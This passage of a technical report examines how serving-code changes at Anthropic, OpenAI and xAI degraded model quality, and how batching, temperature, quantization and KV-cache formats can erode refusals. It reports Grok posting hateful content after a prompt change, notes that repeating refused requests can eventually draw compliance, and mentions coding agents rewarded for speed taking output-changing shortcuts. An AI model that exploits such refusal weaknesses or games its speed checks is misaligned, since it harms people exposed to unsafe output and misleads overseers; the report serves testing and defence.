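| Greedy decoding, A missing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The damage is greatest when the model gives one token nearly all the probability. Suppose A, perhaps the closing bracket in a line of code, has a probability of 0.99 and the others have 0.006, 0.003 and 0.001. With top-p at 0.99, a typical setting for Claude, correct code chooses A every time. Code that drops A picks the other three 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, although their combined probability was only 1%.

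The fault was hard to pin down because it could come and go depending on which operations ran just before or after it, or on whether an engineer had turned on debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic's engineers sent the compiler team a program that reproduced the fault, but the program gave correct results on a CPU.

Anthropic confirmed the effect on Claude Haiku 3.5, and its status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), dates it from August 26 to September 5. The company thinks the fault probably also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It rolled back the new code for Haiku 3.5 first, then for Opus 3 on September 12 after users reported problems that fit the same pattern. Its engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but they rolled back the code there too as a precaution.

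Anthropic found during the investigation that exact top-k was no longer as slow as it had been. It switched to exact top-k and moved some more operations to 32-bit precision, accepting a small loss of efficiency. It also began working with the XLA team on the compiler. The fix can slightly change which tokens near the top-p threshold are included, which alters the distribution of answers, and Anthropic suggests that a few users may benefit from adjusting their top-p setting.

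### Why Anthropic's checks missed the 2025 faults

Before a change reaches everyone, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also try the model themselves and release the change to a small group first. All three faults reached users despite these checks.

One reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. It may produce an odd word in the middle of a calculation and still reach the right total. A benchmark that scores only the total would count the answer as correct, but a user would see the odd word. Even a rare fault can affect many answers. If the code dropped the top token once in every 1,000 steps, about 39% of 500-token answers would contain at least one such error.

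Anthropic also concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. Suppose, in the case of the routing fault, that a model scores 80% on a 1,000-question benchmark, but only 60% on the wrong kind of server. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, the overall score would fall by 0.16 percentage points, which nobody would notice because chance could easily move it by a full point. Misrouting reached 16% only in the worst hour, when the score would have fallen by 3.2 points and an engineer might well have investigated. An evaluation that sent its questions straight to a correctly configured server would have shown no fall at any level of misrouting. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

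Privacy rules slowed the search. Anthropic limits when engineers can look at conversations, especially those users have not submitted as feedback. According to the passage Willison quotes, these limits kept engineers from examining the interactions they needed to reproduce the bugs. The reports they did have were contradictory because each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but Anthropic had no systematic way to match them to recent changes and didn't immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing adjustment.

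Two of the three faults could occur only on TPUs, so tests on NVIDIA or Amazon chips would not have caught them. InfoQ quotes Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who wondered whether the flexibility of running Claude on three kinds of chip was worth slower development and a worse customer experience. Anthropic says it holds all three to strict standards of equivalence, but each change still has to be checked on every platform.

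Mike Hearn, a commenter on Hacker News, pointed out that Anthropic's published program for the compiler bug only prints its results, whereas a proper unit test would compare them with the right answer and run automatically. Anthropic planned to rely on more evaluations instead. Hearn has a point about top-k in particular, because its correct output is easy to state. A test could have compared approximate with exact top-k and failed if the leading token was missing. But it would have had to run on TPUs, at the batch sizes that triggered the fault, because the same test would have passed on a CPU.

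The problems came to light mostly through users. In its status notice, Anthropic says that detailed community reports helped it identify and isolate the faults.

### OpenAI's Codex investigation in October 2025

OpenAI received a similar wave of complaints about Codex, its coding agent, around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on September 15, 2025. Staff saw no obvious problem in their own use or in the main product statistics. The company assigned a group of engineers to look for one, and *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports what they found.

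The engineers again reviewed more than 100 past changes to the Responses API, the layer that handles prompt rendering and output parsing. They also compared the raw tokens that different versions, spanning several months, had sent to the engine. They found two extra newline characters around the section that describes the model's tools, but concluded after further analysis that these did not affect performance. Comparing tokens can detect even an extra blank line in a prompt, but someone still has to find out whether each difference matters.

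The group found a bug in constrained sampling, which holds the model's output to a required format. The bug produced token sequences that were unusual for the model, and the model sometimes changed language partway through a sentence. In one example, an answer about a software project slips from English into Korean. OpenAI said the bug affected under 0.25% of sessions. Users would have seen much the same symptom as in the Claude TPU fault, though the causes were unrelated.

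Evaluations on each type of hardware also showed slightly worse performance on some older machines, which OpenAI removed. When a session gets too long, Codex has the model summarize it and start again from the summary. This was happening in more and more sessions, without any new fault in the code, and OpenAI's evaluations confirmed that results got worse with each summary. The team concluded that several smaller problems had probably combined to cause the complaints, and that no single large one explained them.

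As part of the repair, OpenAI reduced the number of possible setups. It removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn code on or off for some of the traffic, and was removing 80 more. Each independent flag doubles the number of combinations that might behave differently. The company also moved all its employees to the same setup as its customers and improved the feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact machine that had served the request.

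### Claude Code in March and April 2026

From early March 2026, Claude Code users again reported that the product had gotten worse. Fortune (2026) describes cancelled subscriptions and quotes a senior AI executive at AMD who called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Some users felt that Anthropic had dismissed their complaints.

On April 23, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the quality complaints to three separate changes. They affected Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK (a toolkit for building agents) and Claude Cowork (an agent for office work). All three changes were in the product layer, the code that selects which instructions, history and settings to send to the model. The API and the inference layer, which runs the model, were unaffected. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the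 model's weights were also unaffected.

| Change | Active in 2026 | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Deletion of earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Limits on answer length | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

**Effort.** Claude Code lets users choose how long the model thinks before it acts. At the "high" setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought so long that the program seemed frozen, and it used many tokens. Anthropic therefore lowered the default to "medium". In its internal tests, medium gave slightly less intelligent results with much shorter waits on most tasks. The company explained the change in a message inside the program.

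No bug caused this decline. The tests had correctly predicted some loss of quality, but Anthropic had misjudged how much users would mind. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, but most people stayed on the default, medium, as people generally do. After more complaints, Anthropic changed the default back to high.

**Caching.** Claude Code normally keeps Claude's reasoning in the conversation history, so that on later turns the model can use its earlier reasons for each edit. Anthropic's servers cache the processed history, but they discard the cache if a session is idle for long enough, and then have to process the whole history again when the user returns. To reduce this reprocessing, Anthropic planned to have Claude Code delete the older reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour, then carry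 on as usual. The change seemed safe because the cache would already be gone and only idle sessions would be affected.

The code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, but after a session had passed the one-hour mark, every later request made the API keep only the latest block of reasoning. If a session contained ten blocks when the user went to lunch, correct code would delete the first nine when the user returned, then let new ones accumulate. Three turns later, Claude would have blocks 10 to 13, whereas the faulty code would have left it with only block 13. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step disappeared. Claude kept working, but with less and less record of its reasons. Users saw it repeat itself, forget things and choose strange tools.

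The repeated deletions probably also cost users money, although the change was intended to make old sessions cheaper. Each deletion changed the earlier part of the prompt, so the servers could not reuse their cached work on it. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out faster than expected.

The bug passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests (which run the whole product as a user would), automated verification, and use by Anthropic's own staff. To expose it, a test would have had to simulate an hour's break and then continue for several turns. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One, on how messages queue, ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers did not see it even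 when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, which helps it with hard problems but uses more tokens. While preparing Claude Code for the new model, Anthropic added an instruction to its system prompt, the text sent with every request. The instruction limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested the change internally for several weeks and ran a set of evaluations, which showed no harm.

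After further complaints, Anthropic ran broader evaluations, removing lines from the prompt one at a time to measure each one's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic immediately withdrew the instruction, four days after releasing it. Anthropic attributes the harm to the instruction in combination with other prompt changes. The same instruction might do no damage in a different prompt, so it is difficult to judge by itself.

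The three changes affected different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like one vague, general decline. Neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems at first, and the company credits users who sent feedback or posted specific examples. It reset everyone's usage limits. It also decided that more of its staff should use the exact public version of Claude Code, much as OpenAI had done with Codex six months earlier, and tightened its rules for changing the system prompt. Some users Fortune quoted doubted that all the problems were gone.

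### What a perfect reader of the diff could have found

The published accounts give enough detail to judge what most of the changes would have looked like to a reviewer who understood every changed line and reasoned without error but could not run the model.

| Change | Could a perfect reader have found the fault? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT kernels, 2024 | Unclear, because OpenAI has not published the code |
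| Claude routing, August 5, 2025 | Perhaps, with the server settings at hand |
| Claude load balancing, August 29, 2025 | No, because the fault was already in the routing |
| TPU misconfiguration, 2025 | Unclear, because Anthropic gives little detail |
| Claude sampling rewrite, 2025 | No, because the fault was in the compiler |
| Codex constrained sampling, 2025 | Unclear, because OpenAI gives little detail |
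| Claude Code effort, 2026 | The change was obvious, but its effect on users was not |
| Claude Code caching, 2026 | Yes, with the related code at hand |
| Claude Code length limits, 2026 | The change was obvious, but its effect on quality was not |

The caching fault is the clearest case in which a better reading of the code would have been enough to catch the problem. The code was supposed to delete old reasoning once after a long break, but it kept deleting reasoning after that. Seeing this required no knowledge of the model's weights. Opus 4.7 later found the bug in the original changes when Anthropic gave it the related code repositories. Several reviewers had missed the bug, which involved Claude Code's handling of history, the API and the model's extended reasoning. A reviewer who saw only the changed lines might not have known that the deletion would recur.

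The sampling rewrite is at the other extreme. Its diff showed the removal of the December workaround, and a cautious reviewer could have asked whether the workaround did anything else. But the engineers had a convincing answer, which was correct but incomplete. To find the remaining fault by reading, the reviewer would have had to read another company's compiler and work out what it would do at particular batch sizes. An engineer could have found the fault much more easily by running the old and new samplers side by side on TPUs and counting how often each dropped the most probable token.

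Other faults depended on what else was running at the time. The load-balancing change would have been fine if the routing had been correct. A reviewer who knew that short requests were already reaching long-context servers might have caught the problem, but Anthropic itself did not know this on August 29. A count of short requests on those servers before and after the change would have been useful evidence, but a full description of the change would not have helped.

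A reviewer would have understood exactly what the new lines did for both the effort setting and the length limits. But nobody could have deduced from the diff that a 100-word limit would make a coding model score 3% lower on one evaluation, and the evaluations that Anthropic ran before release didn't show the drop either. For the effort setting, tests had shown some loss of quality, and Anthropic decided to accept it. More testing of the same kind would probably have led to the same decision, because Anthropic lacked a good measure of how much the lost quality mattered to users.

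In all of these cases the companies describe lost quality, rather than harmful answers like those xAI's chatbot Grok gave after a code change in July 2025. Anthropic's 2025 faults passed its safety evaluations and other checks. That is weak evidence that refusals were unaffected, because the same checks missed a loss of quality that users could see.

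## What serving changes do to refusals and other safety behavior

In July 2025, a code change led Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, to post hateful content. No comparable public report has turned up of a new kernel, sampling method or quantization level changing what a live model refused. The evidence on those changes comes from experiments, mostly on small open models. The measured effects range from almost nothing to the loss of most refusals.

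### Grok in July 2025

On July 8, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to code upstream of the bot had unexpectedly brought back deprecated instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. xAI made the update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, and it was live for 16 hours before the company temporarily disabled the bot.

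xAI's engineers experimented with the instructions to find the lines responsible. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to go along with hateful posts earlier in a thread, when it should have answered responsibly or refused. The company removed the old code, restructured the system and began to publish Grok's system prompt.

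xAI said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). On this account, the update changed the prompt and not the decoding. The same weights received different tokens, and nothing in xAI's explanation suggests that the kernels or the sampling had changed. The weights still mattered, because another model might have refused to go along with the same instructions.

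The explanation may be incomplete. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Both changes were to the prompt, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. The quoted statement does not include the diff, so it is unclear whether a reviewer would have seen the old instructions in it or only a line that loaded them from another file.

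Grok's replies were public, so people noticed them quickly. A user who privately gets help with a request the model used to refuse has little reason to complain. The lack of public reports about changes to kernels, sampling and quantization is therefore only weak evidence that these changes have not affected refusals.

### How a tiny numerical change can reverse a refusal

Whether a model refuses often depends on the first few tokens of its reply. A reply that opens with "I can't" usually continues as a refusal, while one that opens with "Here are" usually goes on to help. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) cites research that locates refusal mainly in these opening tokens. A serving change that flips a near tie between two candidate tokens can therefore change whether the model refuses if the tie is at the start of the reply, though it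 may change only the wording if the tie comes in the middle.

Suppose that a model has only two possible openings, one that refuses and one that complies. How often it complies depends on how far the refusing opening's logit is ahead:

| Lead of the refusing opening | Complies with greedy decoding | Complies at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0% | 12% |
| 0.02 | 0% | 49.5% |
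| −0.01 | 100% | 50.2% |

A rounding difference of 0.03 could move a request from the third row to the fourth. With greedy decoding, the model would then always comply with a request it had always refused. With sampling, its chance of complying would rise by less than one percentage point. For a request in either of the first two rows, the same difference would have no visible effect. Small rounding differences therefore matter mainly for borderline requests, but sampling can also produce an occasional harmful answer to a request in the second row.

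### Batch size

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) combines four experiments on whether batching changes refusals. The first used three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. It kept the prompts, weights and greedy decoding fixed and varied the serving conditions, mainly the batch size, which ranged from 1 to 32. The safety prompts were harmful requests, questions that might draw out bias, and jailbreaks, which are written to get around a model's refusals. Other prompts tested knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness.

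A flip is a prompt whose scored result changes between two versions, for example from refusal to compliance. Across 31,410 scored answers, automated scoring found flips in 0.51% of safety cases and 0.14% of the others. When one person read 63 candidate flips, only 17 were real changes in behavior. Most of the rest were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a different decision. The corrected rate for safety cases was about 0.16%, close to the 0.14% for other cases. Much of batching's apparent extra effect on safety behavior may therefore have come from the scorer.

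In the second experiment, which covered 15 models and 127,224 records, safety answers showed no general tendency to flip more than answers to ordinary questions, flipping 0.94 times as often. The safety flip rate ranged from zero to 2.39% across models. A model's type of alignment training did not detectably predict its rate. How often batching changed the model's text at all was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.91.

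Across the 15 models, 159 flips went from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance, so batching made the answers slightly more cautious overall. But in the third experiment, which kept the batch at eight requests and varied the other requests in it, 28 of 31 flips went in the unsafe direction.

Neither result supports a general rule about direction. The third experiment had very few flips, and Kadadekar could confirm that the requests had run together in only 22.1% of cases. It also showed no overall change in safety, but it could not have detected a change smaller than about 4.7 percentage points.

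The fourth experiment tested whether the kernels caused the flips. Kadadekar took 55 cases that had flipped in the first experiment and reran them on one type of GPU, first with vLLM's standard kernels and then in its batch-invariant mode. With the standard kernels, 22 of the 55 flips recurred, and in batch-invariant mode none did. All 55 cases had already proved sensitive, so the 22 is not an estimate of how often flips happen. But the contrast is good evidence that batch-dependent arithmetic caused those flips on that setup.

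Batch-invariant kernels could still settle a nearly tied harmful request as compliance every time.

### Speculative decoding and number formats

*Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) found no detectable effect on safety when it tested whether a small model with weak refusals could influence the final answers in speculative decoding. The tests used greedy decoding on vLLM. In the main comparison, which used three pairs of Llama and Qwen models, 267 of 2,859 answers had different text under the strict acceptance rule, but only 10 of those changed between safe and unsafe according to the automated scorer.

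Kadadekar also trained a small model to prefer harmful answers and used it to propose tokens. All 4,006 answers were identical to those produced with the ordinary small model. In theory, the answers should match, because at temperature zero the strict rule keeps a proposed token only if the large model would have chosen it. The experiment shows that the tested code followed this rule.

When the same study switched the arithmetic from fp16 to bf16, 36–53% of the output changed, but no safety rate moved by more than 3 percentage points. In one pair of models, for example, the refusal rate went from 79% to 78%. The models in these matched comparisons had at most 3 billion parameters, and the results do not cover sampling at higher temperatures.

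### Random seeds, temperature and repeated requests

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds (the numbers that start the random choices in sampling) at each of four temperatures. The weights, prompts and other sampling settings stayed the same. An AI judge labeled each of the 70,080 replies as refusing, partly helping or complying.

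Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 replies. To separate the effect of seeds from that of temperature, Larsen also counted the requests whose label changed between seeds at a single temperature:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
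| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

A seed should make no difference at temperature zero. The changes in that row come partly from rounding that varies between runs and partly from the judge, which sometimes labeled identical replies differently. Qwen 2.5's five greedy replies were identical for only 17.6% of requests, compared with 73.4% for Llama.

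The 7.8% average and the batching study's 0.16% measure different things. Larsen used only harmful requests, compared five replies at a time, and counted a move from refusal to partial help as a change. Counting partial help as refusal would reduce the overall share of inconsistent requests from 24.9% to 11.4%.

Decisions were least consistent for requests whose harm is debatable. Among 112 requests that Larsen classed as involving copyright, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 replies to a request had the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm was unstable. This fits the idea that decisions flip mostly when a request is near the boundary between refusing and complying.

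Higher temperature made decisions less consistent, but it did not make the models comply more often on average. The lowest compliance rate, 3.0%, came at temperature 1, where Larsen suggests some replies may have been too incoherent to help anyone. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that a higher temperature made Llama-based models more harmful on average but had no discernible effect on Mistral-based ones. Earlier work, including *Q-resafe* (2025), also found that changing only the decoding settings can weaken refusals.

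*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-4o, on about 90 prompts from 18 risk categories. Each model answered each prompt 100 times at temperature zero. For every model, more prompts had produced at least one failure after 100 replies than after three.

Some of that drop is bound to happen. If a prompt produces a bad answer 1% of the time, three independent attempts have a 3% chance of revealing it, and 100 attempts have a 63% chance. The failure rates are more informative. Google's Gemma 3N gave harmful answers 5.4% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B 1.3%, which would be about 5,400 and 1,300 harmful answers per 100,000 similar requests.

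Temperature had little effect on the overall failure rate of three of Broadwater's models, but the rate for GPT-OSS-20B fell from about 8% at temperature zero to 3% at 0.8. Most of its failures at temperature zero were gibberish, so the drop does not necessarily mean the model became safer.

### Quantized weights

Quantizing a model's weights introduces rounding errors that stay the same for every request, so they can shift the model's behavior consistently. Batching errors vary with the load and may push different requests in different directions.

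Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine models at three levels of precision and six temperatures, collecting about 322,000 responses. For seven of the nine, moving from 16-bit to 4-bit weights left the attack success rate unchanged or lowered it. The clearest harm was to SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safety to begin with and whose attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Raising the temperature made decisions much less stable in vulnerable models, even where the average attack success rate changed little. Quantization and higher temperature did not generally worsen each other's effects.

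*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) found much larger losses. The study compared 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, refusals fell by at least 10 percentage points while a measure of text quality stayed within 2 points of its original value or improved. In the most extreme case, the refusal rate of a 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B fell by 68 percentage points while its quality score rose by 8.5 points, so an engineer who checked only quality could have approved it.

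The results differed greatly between formats. GGUF is a family of file formats used with llama.cpp, while AWQ and GPTQ are methods that use sample data to choose the rounded values. The largest changes in refusal rate, as labeled by an AI judge, were:

| Format | Largest change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|
| GGUF, 8-bit | 2.6 |
| GGUF, 6-bit | 1.8 |
| GGUF, 5-bit | 2.7 |
| GGUF, 4-bit | 2.7 |
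| GGUF, 3-bit | 8.2 |
| GGUF, 2-bit | 16.4 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 56.8 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 51.4 |

The judge's figures are lower than those from the study's direct refusal score, which gave the 68-point fall. Both measures show that two 4-bit versions of a model can behave very differently.

Kaya tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and found that 4-bit versions could be either less or more likely to give harmful answers. On 400 jailbreak prompts, the original Llama 3.2 3B complied 45.0% of the time and a 4-bit version 34.8%. The 4-bit version also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so better recognition of harm does not fully explain the drop. In a separate test designed to make refusal harder, a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful answers 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%.

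To test whether any error of the same size would have these effects, Kaya added random errors to the original weights. Across six versions, Llama's compliance fell by only 1.1 points on average, compared with about 10 for the real 4-bit version. Halving the real rounding errors still reduced compliance by 5.8 points, while the model's ability to predict ordinary text barely changed. The pattern of the errors therefore mattered as well as their size, and a routine quality check could easily have missed the effect.

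This helps explain why studies disagree. With AWQ, Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate fell by almost 23 points in Kadadekar's study but showed no clear shift in Kaya's. The two studies used different builds and prompts, so neither result refutes the other. Kaya also cites a 2025 audit of 66 quantized versions by Kharinaev and colleagues, which found no method consistently safest. A reviewer cannot tell what the resulting model will refuse just from knowing that a diff introduces "4-bit AWQ".

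An 8-bit version is usually a safer choice. In Kaya's harder test, 8-bit weights changed the labels of 3–10% of prompts, but the changes largely canceled out, so the overall rates moved by at most 1.2 points.

### Quantized KV caches

An operator can also leave the weights alone and quantize only the KV cache. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, did this with eleven models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, using greedy decoding throughout. They measured the share of a model's original refusals that turned into compliance:

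| Model | KV cache format | Refusals lost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4-bit | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 4-bit | 15.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4-bit | 90.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3-bit | 0.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2-bit | 91.8% |

Some of these failures would be obvious. Qwen's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was already about 1,800 times its normal value with a 6-bit cache. Mistral is more worrying because it lost more than a seventh of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%, so an operator who relied on perplexity would have seen almost nothing wrong.

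Xu and colleagues attribute much of the damage to quantization using one scale for many numbers. A 4-bit cache has 15 steps between its lowest and highest values. If the largest component spans a range of 150, each step is 10. A component that spans only 3 then loses nearly all its detail, although with its own scale its steps would be 0.2. In some models, refusal depends on these small components. Separate scales help less in models where it depends on the large components or on many layers.

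They also tested 8-bit floating-point caches in vLLM, a setting that operators use. Qwen lost 7.1% of its refusals with one 8-bit format and 30.3% with a coarser one. It lost only 0.2% with a simulated 8-bit cache that used evenly spaced values, so the number of bits alone was again a poor predictor of the loss. This was a laboratory test on production software, and no live service reported the loss. But a one-line diff in a configuration file could select the coarser format.

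The damage was often avoidable. With a 4-bit cache, keeping Qwen's first two layers at 16 bits cut the loss from 90.3% to 1.9% and used about 7% more cache memory.

### Comparing the effects

The experiments used different models, prompts and scoring methods, so their figures support only a rough comparison.

| Change | Size of models | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 1–3 billion | About 0.16% of answers flipped after manual correction |
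| Temperature, 0 to 1 | 7–12 billion | Requests with inconsistent labels rose from 7.8% to 19.4% |
| 8-bit weights | 3–4 billion | 3–10% of labels changed, but overall rates hardly moved |
| 4-bit weights | 1–7 billion | From little change to a 68-point fall in refusals |
| 4-bit KV cache | 7–47 billion | From under 1% to 90% of refusals lost |

Batching has a smaller effect than temperature or quantization, and Kadadekar concludes that quantization matters far more. Temperature and quantization are harder to rank. Raising the temperature mostly makes a model's decisions less consistent, so someone who repeats a refused request may eventually get an answer. Quantization can make a model less likely to refuse on every attempt, but many quantized models refuse as often as they did before. Prasad and Pal measured both effects in the same models and considered sampling the larger risk.

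A skeptic could reasonably say that a 0.16% flip rate is too low to justify special review, particularly on a service that samples its answers and already gives inconsistent decisions. Kadadekar replies that a model should refuse certain requests consistently, so even rare flips matter if they lean in an unsafe direction.

The direction of the flips can greatly change how many harmful answers a service gives. Suppose a service receives a million harmful requests, and a batching change flips 1,600 of them (0.16%). If the flips split evenly, the number of harmful answers stays the same. The service gives about 520 fewer harmful answers if they split as in the 15-model experiment, and about 1,290 more if they split as in the experiment on shared batches. The evidence does not show which split a large commercial model would have, or whether its flip rate would be near 0.16%.

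Ordinary changes in batch size probably seldom justify a dedicated safety investigation. The same is not true of quantization, where some of the measured safety losses are large and common quality measures missed them. The batching results also don't apply to bugs. Those experiments measured rounding in code that otherwise worked as intended, so their low flip rates don't indicate how much harm a bug could do by feeding a model the wrong instructions, as Grok's update did.

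## Testing new serving code against a trusted implementation

An engineer can't write down a model's correct reply in advance, but often has a program that already runs the model correctly. This program, called a reference implementation, might be the version in production or a slower one that people trust because it is simple. Differential testing gives the same input to the reference and the new code and compares the results, so it needs only two programs that ought to agree. Developers already do much of this by hand. Gu and colleagues analyzed the causes of 70 silent errors, and in about half of these cases developers had compared the faulty engine with another framework.

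### Scoring the same text with both versions

To test a new attention kernel, for example, an engineer could:

1. Load the same weights into the old and new versions.
2. Choose some texts and turn them into token IDs once, so that both versions read the same sequence.
3. Run both versions over each text, recording the logits at every position and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers that each layer passes to the next.
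4. Convert the logits to probabilities and compare the two versions position by position.

This procedure starts from token IDs, so it skips prompt rendering. If the engineer supplied the IDs directly, it would not reveal a missing beginning-of-sequence token, the problem that lowered Gemma 3's accuracy on vLLM. Checking a change to a chat template requires first comparing the exact token sequences that the two versions produce from the same messages.

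During the test, both versions read the same text instead of generating their own. At each position, each version computes its probabilities for the next token, then continues from the token that is actually in the text, even if it would have chosen a different one. Engineers call this teacher forcing. According to *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026), it isolates the effect at each position from any earlier divergence.

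Suppose the new version ranks a different token highest than the trusted version does at one position in 500, at random. If both versions wrote 500-token answers with greedy decoding, about 63% of the pairs would diverge, after which the two versions would be working from different inputs. If both were given the same fixed text instead, they would agree at 99.8% of positions, and the engineer could examine each disagreement.

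When two implementations each generate an answer freely, the answers often diverge even if the algorithm is correct. In *Evaluating Losslessness in Speculative Decoding Under Finite-Precision Inference*, Koziev, Sinev and Oseledets (2026) tested a method that should in theory reproduce a model's ordinary output exactly. In bf16, only 45% of its answers to 1,190 prompts matched that output exactly.

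### Measuring the difference

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence expresses the difference between two probability distributions as one number. If the old version gives token i the probability pᵢ and the new version gives it qᵢ, then

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The result is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Each term is multiplied by pᵢ, so differences count most where the old version puts most of its probability.

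The earlier fault, which changed the probabilities of four tokens from 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 to 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, gives a KL divergence of 0.094. A milder fault that changed them to 0.58, 0.26, 0.105 and 0.055 would give about 0.0009.

Small values like the second are easy to miscalculate. That 0.0009 is the sum of a positive term of 0.0203 and negative terms totaling −0.0194, so slight rounding errors in the terms can exceed the total. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) compared two ways of running the same model over a text, one with cached results and one without. PyTorch's official KL function was off by more than 600% in both 32-bit and fp16 arithmetic. Calculating the KL directly from the logits gave a result within 0.05% of the right value. A reviewer who sees a tiny KL figure in a change description therefore needs to know how the engineer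 computed it.

Storage is another practical problem. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) gives the example of a model with 248,320 possible tokens, for which a full distribution takes about 485 KB per position and a record of the 60 most probable tokens takes 480 bytes. But if one of the old version's top tokens is missing from the new version's list, the new version's probability for that token is recorded as zero and the divergence becomes infinite. The test has to give such tokens a small minimum probability or report them separately.

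Averages can also hide the positions that matter most. If the KL divergence is 0.094 at one position and zero at the other 499, the average is about 0.0002. Refusals depend heavily on the first few tokens of a reply, so a test for changes in refusals should report the divergence at those positions separately.

### Setting the tolerance

Two correct versions can round differently, so the engineer has to decide how large a difference to accept. Comparing the old code with itself shows how much its output already varies. These runs have to vary whatever varies in production, such as the batch size, because runs with identical batches may match bit for bit, which would suggest a tolerance of zero, and that is too strict.

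Chordiya (2026), in *Lossless but Not Free*, found variation of this kind on a laptop running a quantized model. Processing the last five tokens of a text together, rather than one at a time, changed the logits by up to about 0.1, enough to reverse near ties. If a new kernel changed the logits by 0.05 on that machine, the difference would be within the existing variation, but a change of 2 would exceed it.

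*SpecPilot* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2026) built this idea into an automatic check on code written by AI agents. The agents were asked to speed up speculative decoding in SGLang, and an agent rewarded for speed may take a numerical shortcut that changes the output. The new system generates answers with greedy decoding, and the unmodified engine then scores them by teacher forcing. A token counts as a mismatch if the unmodified engine ranks another token higher. The unmodified system's own answers had mismatches at 0.72% of tokens, nearly all of them near ties. A new system fails if its mismatch rate is more than 0.5 percentage points above the unmodified system's, at 95% confidence.

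On its own, this rule would let through a fault that changed one token in 400, which would affect most 500-token answers. Li and colleagues therefore also measure the gap in log-probability between the engine's own choice and each token in the answer. When speculative decoding in the unmodified system first departed from ordinary decoding, the two candidate tokens differed by at most 0.232 in log-probability. Rounding this up to 0.25 and doubling it gives a limit of 0.5, at which the engine assigns its own choice about 1.65 times the probability of the token in the answer. A system fails if it exceeds this limit more often than the unmodified one, not counting cases that an audit can explain.

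To test the check, Li and colleagues planted a fault that raised the logits of every seventh token in the vocabulary by 2, but only after an answer had reached 2,048 tokens. The results for Qwen3.8-27B were:

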